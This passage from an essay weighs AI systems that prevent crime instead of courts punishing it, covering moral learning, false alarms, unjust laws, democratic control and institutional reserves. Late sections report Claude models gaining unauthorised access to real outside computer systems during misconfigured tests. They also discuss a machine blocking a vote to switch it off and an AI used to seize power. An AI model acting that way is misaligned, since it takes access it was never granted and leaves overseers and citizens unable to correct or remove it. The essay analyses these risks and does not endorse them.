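Rich worries that if technology makes a crime impossible, courts will have nobody to punish for it, and people will miss the lesson that the act is wrong as well as impossible. The better the technology works, the less the courts teach this lesson. Rich thinks this may matter less for acts that are wrong mainly because the law forbids them, such as breaking a technical regulation.

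Blocking a crime could also strengthen the rule against it. Rich suggests that once an act is practically impossible, some people may come to see it as "not done" and put pressure on anyone who still wants to do it. But he doubts this could fully replace moral education, because wanting to fit in is different from understanding why something is wrong. Wanting to fit in could also lead people to obey unimportant rules without thinking.

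But people probably learn little about why murder is wrong from seeing murderers punished. Parents are more likely to teach a boy not to hurt others by asking how he thinks his sister felt when he bit her than by taking him to a trial. Harris recommends this kind of upbringing, in which children learn not to cause pain and to put themselves in other people's shoes, along with education and wide reading. He considers these methods tried and tested, though he cites no studies of children.

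In a 1981 developmental psychology study by Judith Smetana, preschool children tended to say that hitting another child would be wrong even if there were no rule against it. They were less likely to say this about things like not putting toys away in the right place. This suggests that even very young children have some reason besides adults' rules for thinking hitting is wrong. But the children had presumably seen adults get angry about hitting, and they lived in a world where children can hit each other, so the study can't show what they would have thought in a world without violence.

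Most preventive AIs would still let people learn from minor wrongs. Harris complained that the God Machine would prevent anyone from learning from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that whatever someone might learn by committing a murder isn't worth the murder. A girl who steals her friend's bicycle and then finds her crying learns something that also applies to worse wrongs than theft. Even now, almost nobody learns that murder is wrong by committing one. Brownsword considers a similar compromise, in which technology prevents only the gravest harms and Alex can still get up to minor mischief.

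An AI that stopped small wrongs too would be a greater danger to moral learning. Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss the philosopher Shannon Vallor's thought experiment about an ancient Athens whose laws work so smoothly that the citizens barely notice them. The Athenians almost never do wrong, but they can't explain why their actions are good or what a good life would be. Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that the technology has done too much for them to count as moral beings. But these laws guide everything the Athenians do, and apparently nobody ever discusses the reasons. An AI that prevented only serious harm need not cause either problem. If the laws had only stopped the Athenians from killing each other, the citizens would still have had to work out how to treat their friends.

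Günther worries about a system more like Vallor's. He thinks AI could be used to pursue two ideals at once, by telling each person exactly what the law requires and making sure they do it. In an example he takes from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, a driver with twelve years' experience gets a personal speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. She doesn't have to judge what speed is safe, or make herself obey the limit if the car keeps to it automatically.

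Günther argues that people hold one another responsible because they assume that everyone can work out what a rule requires and find the will to follow it. If machines did both, this practice could become unnecessary. People would then lose those abilities through lack of use, along with the ability to criticise the rules. Günther offers no data for this argument, and he says that it is a question of degree. He thinks it would be hard to object to a car that slows itself down or won't start for a drunk driver.

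The argument that people would lose moral judgement seems weakest for murder. Most people need very little judgement to decide not to kill someone, so they wouldn't lose much practice if an AI made murder impossible. They need far more to decide whether to report a friend who is cheating on his taxes, or how much to help a neighbour who drinks too much. Even without blocking any action, an AI that told everybody the right answer to such questions might damage moral judgement more than one that prevented every murder.

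Beyleveld and Brownsword think preventive technology can be acceptable if it stays connected to the community's moral reasoning. People who already obey the law for moral reasons would lose the chance to show it. They might also stop thinking of obedience as a moral duty, which Beyleveld and Brownsword consider the more serious risk. Opportunists would do less harm, but others might not notice that opportunists still needed moral persuasion. People who object to a law on moral grounds would lose the chance to break it. But moral persuasion in a courtroom comes too late for the victim. Beyleveld and Brownsword don't think either prevention or courtroom persuasion is obviously better, but they insist that people must continue to understand why the technology restricts them.

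In practice, this might mean that schools teach children why knife blades retract, and that a court publicly condemns Colin even if it doesn't punish him. The public could learn much the same lesson from seeing an attempted murder condemned as from seeing a murder punished. That would answer much of Rich's worry about drones and retracting blades, as long as courts could still tell who had meant to kill. The God Machine would leave no attempt to condemn, so parents, teachers and novelists would have to teach the lesson without the courts' help.

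### Do threats weaken conscience?

Many people already obey the law partly from fear, so preventive AI shouldn't be compared with a world in which people refrain from crime out of pure goodness. Fear would play a larger part if punishment were certain. Brownsword thinks it would then dominate people's reasoning, so that they would usually do the right thing for the wrong reason. In Plato's story of the Ring of Gyges, a ring makes its wearer invisible. Someone who stays honest while wearing it shows that he isn't acting from fear, but nobody could show this if the authorities caught every offender. Perfect enforcement might therefore be as bad for moral motivation as prevention is, while also causing more suffering.

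Beyleveld and Brownsword cite an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini which suggests that penalties can weaken moral motives. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), they studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late, and late pick-ups there roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine about three months later, parents were still late just as often. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but after the fine was introduced they saw her time as something they could buy.

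In 2006, the psychologist Laetitia Mulder and colleagues found a related effect on trust. They had people play games in which each player could cooperate or act selfishly, sometimes with a penalty for selfishness. After the experimenters removed the penalty, players who had experienced it trusted the others less than players who had never had one. Where trust was initially high, they also cooperated less. A player who sees others cooperate under a penalty cannot tell whether they would have cooperated without it.

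Neither finding is strong evidence about murder. The fine in Haifa was small, and a parent might reasonably think that paying it made up for being late, but nobody would think a prison sentence made up for killing someone. Penalties also often work while they are in force, as they did for Fehr and Gächter's students in Zurich. Neither study involved technology that made the bad behaviour impossible, so both are better evidence about the side effects of punishment than of prevention.

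The study of trust does suggest one way prevention could go wrong. If an AI had stopped all violence for fifty years, Ruth would have no evidence about which of her neighbours would be peaceful without it. Nearly all of them might be, but if the AI broke down one night, she and they might be frightened enough of each other to look for weapons. People who live with the threat of punishment have a little more evidence, because they know the police can't be everywhere and that most of their neighbours have never attacked anyone.

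## Who would answer for the AI's mistakes and abuses?

In most of the examples so far, the AI stops only people who are about to do something terrible, and nobody uses it for anything else. A real system would sometimes stop the wrong person, and the people running it might use it to enforce a bad law or to keep themselves in power. Courts also convict innocent people and serve tyrants, but a prisoner at least knows that something has happened to him and can usually find out who did it.

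### A hundred false alarms

Suppose that on any given day, ten people in a city of a million are about to commit a serious offence. An AI checks everyone once a day and correctly identifies 99.9% of the people who are about to offend and 99.9% of those who aren't. It will probably stop all ten offenders, but it will also stop 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 1,000 innocent people. Someone the AI has just stopped is therefore about 99% likely to be innocent.

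This happens because there are so many more innocent people to be wrong about. The AI would have to be far more accurate about them to bring the numbers down:

| Share of innocent people the AI stops by mistake | Innocent people it stops each day | Innocent people it stops for each offender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.1 |

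The mistakes in the top row average about one wrongful stop per resident every three years, but they probably wouldn't fall evenly. A butcher, or an actor rehearsing a stabbing, would look suspicious far more often than an accountant.

An AI can avoid many of these mistakes by waiting. The God Machine has to act on what Colin is thinking, and plenty of people think about killing someone without doing it. A drone that waits until the knife is an inch from Ruth's ribs has much better evidence. But Ruth gets a fright, and if the drone fails, there is no time to try anything else.

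How much the mistakes matter depends on what happens to the people the AI stops. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Rich recommends nearly the reverse for cars that refuse to start for drunk drivers. He would set the cut-off slightly below the legal limit, so the car would also stop some people who are just sober enough to drive. He thinks this is reasonable because punishment does so much more damage than prevention. A woman stopped just under the limit has to pay for a taxi, but if she were wrongly convicted, she might lose her job. Stopping her also makes the roads a little safer, because alcohol makes people worse drivers even at legal levels.

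Rich is more worried about a sober driver whose car won't start because the device is broken. She may be unable to get to work or see a doctor. In a worse case, a man might get past the AI and attack a woman in her kitchen. If she grabs a knife to defend herself and the blade retracts, she is worse off than if the AI had never existed.

A false alarm also does more harm if other people hear about it. Rich points out that an allegation of attempted crime can damage someone's reputation. If the drone reports every incident to the police, the butcher's neighbours may start to wonder about him. If courts impose even a small penalty for blocked attempts, they can't treat the AI's decision as proof. A court that did so in this city would convict about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. That error rate is too high for giving people criminal records, even if it might be tolerable when the only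 consequence is a taxi fare.

The city could pay compensation. At £50 for each of the 1,000 people, this would come to about £18 million a year, or £18 per resident. But if it paid everyone the AI stopped, Leo could earn £50 a day by trying to steal bicycles. So somebody would have to decide who was innocent, which is a large part of what criminal courts already do. Rich says the government should make sure these systems keep a meaningful record of their decisions and that people can challenge the technology behind them. The God Machine would be very difficult to challenge, because the people it had wrongly stopped wouldn't know they had anything to complain about.

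### Laws that nobody can break

Rich argues that breaking an unjust law may be the best way to challenge it, or the only way, and uses the Loving case as an example. Virginia convicted Richard Loving, who was white, and Mildred Jeter, who was not, for marrying in 1958. They challenged their convictions, and in 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage. The court also struck down Texas's ban on burning the American flag after the state convicted Gregory Lee Johnson under it, and Texas's ban on gay sex after John Geddes Lawrence and Tyrone Garner challenged their convictions.

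A God Machine programmed by Virginia's legislators could have made Richard Loving forget that he meant to propose. With no marriage and no conviction, the Supreme Court would have had no case to hear. Rich worries that people whose choices are blocked this way may not notice that an option has disappeared, or may not realise that the government removed it. Trials let the public see how a law is applied and complain about it. Without them, a law might remain long after most people had stopped supporting it.

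But this depends on the block being hidden. In Massachusetts, officials refused marriage licences to several same-sex couples, who sued and won in 2003. Although the couples hadn't been able to break the law, they could still challenge it in court because they knew who had stopped them. A car that can't exceed a badly chosen speed limit would also annoy its driver every day.

Perfect *enforcement* might expose bad laws even faster. In Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, the lawyer Steven Foster imagines speed cameras that catch every car going one mile per hour over the limit. Drivers would complain, and their representatives would have to raise the limit. Foster presents this as the best argument for perfect enforcement. He still opposes it, partly because a prosecutor can now decline to bring a case, a jury can acquit and a governor can pardon, and none of them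 could do so if a machine acted first.

Even a visible block rules out civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to protest against it. Punishment leaves room for such protest, which is an odd but real advantage over prevention. A web post by Stanford CIS (2010), a centre for the study of law and the internet, gives two examples. Rosa Parks would never get to the front of the bus, and the government would take Henry David Thoreau's tax out of his pay before he could refuse to hand it over. Rich adds the Americans who burned their draft cards during the Vietnam War. Burning a draft card means very little unless it is illegal. A protester who risks prison also shows other people how much she cares, and she can do that only if breaking the law is punishable rather than impossible.

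It hardly applies to murder, since nobody needs to kill anyone to protest against the law on killing. The same post takes up the internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain's question of whether people who could switch off murder would really decline to do so. But the law on killing has changed in some places, partly because people broke it. In 1973 a Dutch court convicted a doctor, Geertruida Postma, of ending the life of her seriously ill mother, who had asked to die. She received a one-week suspended sentence, and the case helped to start the debate that led the Netherlands to legalise euthanasia. An AI that had stopped Postma would have enforced a rule that many Dutch people turned out not to believe in.

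One remedy is to build in exceptions. Rich discusses a man who has been drinking and is the only person who can drive his pregnant wife to hospital. The car could have an emergency override that also alerts the police. But drunk people are bad at judging what counts as an emergency, and sober people with faulty devices would have to explain themselves to an officer. Rich also suggests that a car without an override might persuade the husband not to drink in the last weeks of the pregnancy. An emergency override also would not have helped the Lovings.

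Public logs would have helped them more. A law could require the government to tell people whenever the AI stopped them and to publish how often it enforced each law. If Virginia had announced that its AI had prevented 300 marriages that year, people could at least have argued about it. But logs can also expose the people listed in them. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, mentions bars that record information from customers' driving licences when checking their ages, which creates a list of who drinks there. A list of the 300 couples would have helped anyone who wanted to harass them. Leaving out the names may not be enough, since Rich warns that it is hard to make such data truly anonymous.

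The simplest remedy is for the AI to block only acts that hardly anybody defends and leave disputed laws to the courts. Keeping the list short might be hard, because blocking one more kind of act would cost the AI's owners almost nothing. Philosophy Bear notes that house arrest could have replaced prison for many people but has often become a cheap way to confine more people while the prisons stay as full as before.

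### Who controls the list

Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu reply that a democratically elected assembly could review the machine regularly and change its rules for borderline acts. Killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented would stay permanently on a black list. Certain other acts would stay on a white list of acts the machine must always allow. If assembly members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision.

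Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy but point out that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's election in 1933. (Hitler was appointed chancellor, not elected, though his party held the most seats.) A permanent ban on torture is attractive, and Germany's present constitution forbids amending its requirement to respect human dignity. But German judges enforce that rule, and anyone can read their reasons and argue with them. Under the God Machine, a member of the assembly who rose to question the black list might forget her reason for doing so. She could never be sure that her vote was her own, so it is hard to see what the assembly's review would be worth.

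The assembly might also be unable to switch the machine off. Doing so would make murder possible again, so a machine that protected the black list might have to block the vote. Persson and Savulescu consider the worry that the machine might malfunction, but they reply that God might be no more reliable, given that he allows people to torture children. That comparison doesn't help an assembly deal with a malfunction, such as the machine making people forget their own names.

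Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that an AI's good intentions would not solve the problem. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970, of computers taking control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, replies that a pet with a kind owner still isn't free. He relies on Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of domination. A government can have power over its citizens without dominating them, but only if they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, which nobody could do to a superintelligent AI.

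Sparrow thinks that even if the AI carried out whatever people decided together, they would still depend on its willingness to keep doing so. They would be unfree even if it were certain never to *want* to harm anyone. To be free, they would need an AI that was unable to harm them, and Sparrow doubts that people could impose such a limit on something so much cleverer than they are. Fixing its goals permanently would also be risky, because its idea of what people need might come to differ from theirs. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people have strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

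Sparrow's argument is persuasive about something like Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would control all the matter in the solar system, but much less persuasive about a knife with a retracting blade. Sparrow also says little about the power that people already have over one another. A woman with a violent husband, for example, lives at his mercy. A preventive AI would free her from him but put them both at its mercy. She might reasonably accept that if she and her neighbours could get rid of the AI later.

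An AI that prevents all violence would also prevent violent revolutions. If it treated everyone alike, it would stop the police from shooting protesters too, and a tyrant would lose most of his power to frighten people. But whoever controlled the AI could exempt the police. Philosophy Bear therefore thinks that technologies like the slap-drone should arrive only after better political systems exist, though a crude slap-drone may already be feasible. Waiting seems sensible, but most governments believe their political system is already good enough, and people will continue to be murdered in the meantime. A good political system could also become a bad one after installing the AI, so even people who waited would need a way to remove the AI from its operators' control.

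### Punishing the operators

If an official named Nadia were in charge of the AI, she could sell her brother an exemption from it or have it stop opposition politicians from leaving their homes. Nobody could count on the AI to prevent this, because Nadia would decide what it prevents. Like Leo's cousin with the jammer, she could keep the AI from stopping a crime, but she could do it across the whole country. So at least the few people who control the AI would still need to fear punishment, even if it stopped everyone else from committing crimes.

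The threat of punishment would deter petty corruption better than it would deter a coup. If Nadia sells one exemption, the gain is modest and a court may well convict her. If she uses the AI to take over the country, the gain is enormous, and the chance of conviction falls to nearly zero once she has succeeded, because the AI could stop police officers from using force to arrest her.

It would be safer to keep Nadia from taking over in the first place. For example, officials from several separate institutions might have to agree before anyone could change the AI's rules. The courts could hold their own copy of its logs and a switch that doesn't go through Nadia's office. These arrangements are also a kind of prevention, but they depend on people who are willing to refuse her orders and can expect a court to back them up.

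If the AI made its own rules, there might be no one like Nadia to put on trial. *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in a Harvard law journal, expects AI agents to make and enforce law as well as be subject to it. It warns that this will raise questions about legal institutions whose legitimacy rests on their human origins. Someone the AI had wrongly stopped might then have to appeal to the same AI.

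Honest mistakes raise a different problem, because several people may share the blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A court would have to divide the responsibility between Anthropic and its partner, and perhaps ask whether the model should have realised that the systems were real. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the best explanation was the misconfiguration rather than any misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim.

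Anthropic could investigate only because it had kept records. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. Staff found the fourth while gathering transcripts for outside evaluators. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A preventive AI watching a million people every day would produce records on at least that scale, and people would probably need other AIs to read them.

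### Could anyone trust today's AI with this?

Nobody should give a current AI this kind of power. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

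People can reasonably trust a model with office work because it is too weak to do much damage. That reason wouldn't apply to a preventive AI, which would need to be far more capable, enough to overpower everybody.

A newer assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more of the company's private data. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister about stronger systems. According to Inc. Russia, the institute said in the letter that researchers have no reliable evidence that existing safety measures will keep such systems under control. It also said developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders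 often can't check whether developers keep to them.

Outside checks on AI companies are improving, but they depend heavily on the companies' consent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators should not hold shares in the firm they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will fund the evaluation directly. A country that let a company run its preventive AI would need inspectors whom the company could not pay or turn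 away.

### Keeping the courts open

A preventive AI might break down, or voters might decide to withdraw it. If it had worked for thirty years by then, hardly any detective under fifty would have investigated a murder. A small penalty is enough to deter Leo while the AI blocks nearly every theft, but deterring him when it fails takes a much larger one. The law should therefore set out in advance the full penalties for crimes committed while the AI is down. Leo also has to believe that somebody could catch and convict him, which takes trained people who have stayed in practice.

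Keeping a reserve of police, judges and empty cells would cost money even in years when nobody needed it. If the reserve cost £1 billion a year and the AI had a 2% chance each year of a long breakdown, the reserve would be worth having as long as a breakdown without it would do at least £50 billion more damage than a breakdown with it. In a large country, a few months in which nobody could investigate a murder or hold a murderer might easily do that much damage.

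Much of the reserve would have other work in the meantime. Judges could hear complaints from people the AI had wrongly stopped, and try the electrician who hid £3,000 from the tax office. They would also decide which blocked attempts were genuine, and might occasionally have to try someone like Nadia. The prisons could be nearly empty. Firefighters can stay ready by practising without real house fires, so the need to stay ready is no reason to keep Frank in a cell for another sixteen years.

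Institutions with little to do may look for more work. Police officers with no burglars to catch might start arresting people for shoving in queues, so legislators would have to limit what the reserve could be used for. But closing the reserve would be more dangerous than keeping it. If a country had dismissed its detectives and closed its courts, its voters could hardly switch off the AI, however badly Nadia ran it, because they would have nothing to replace it with.
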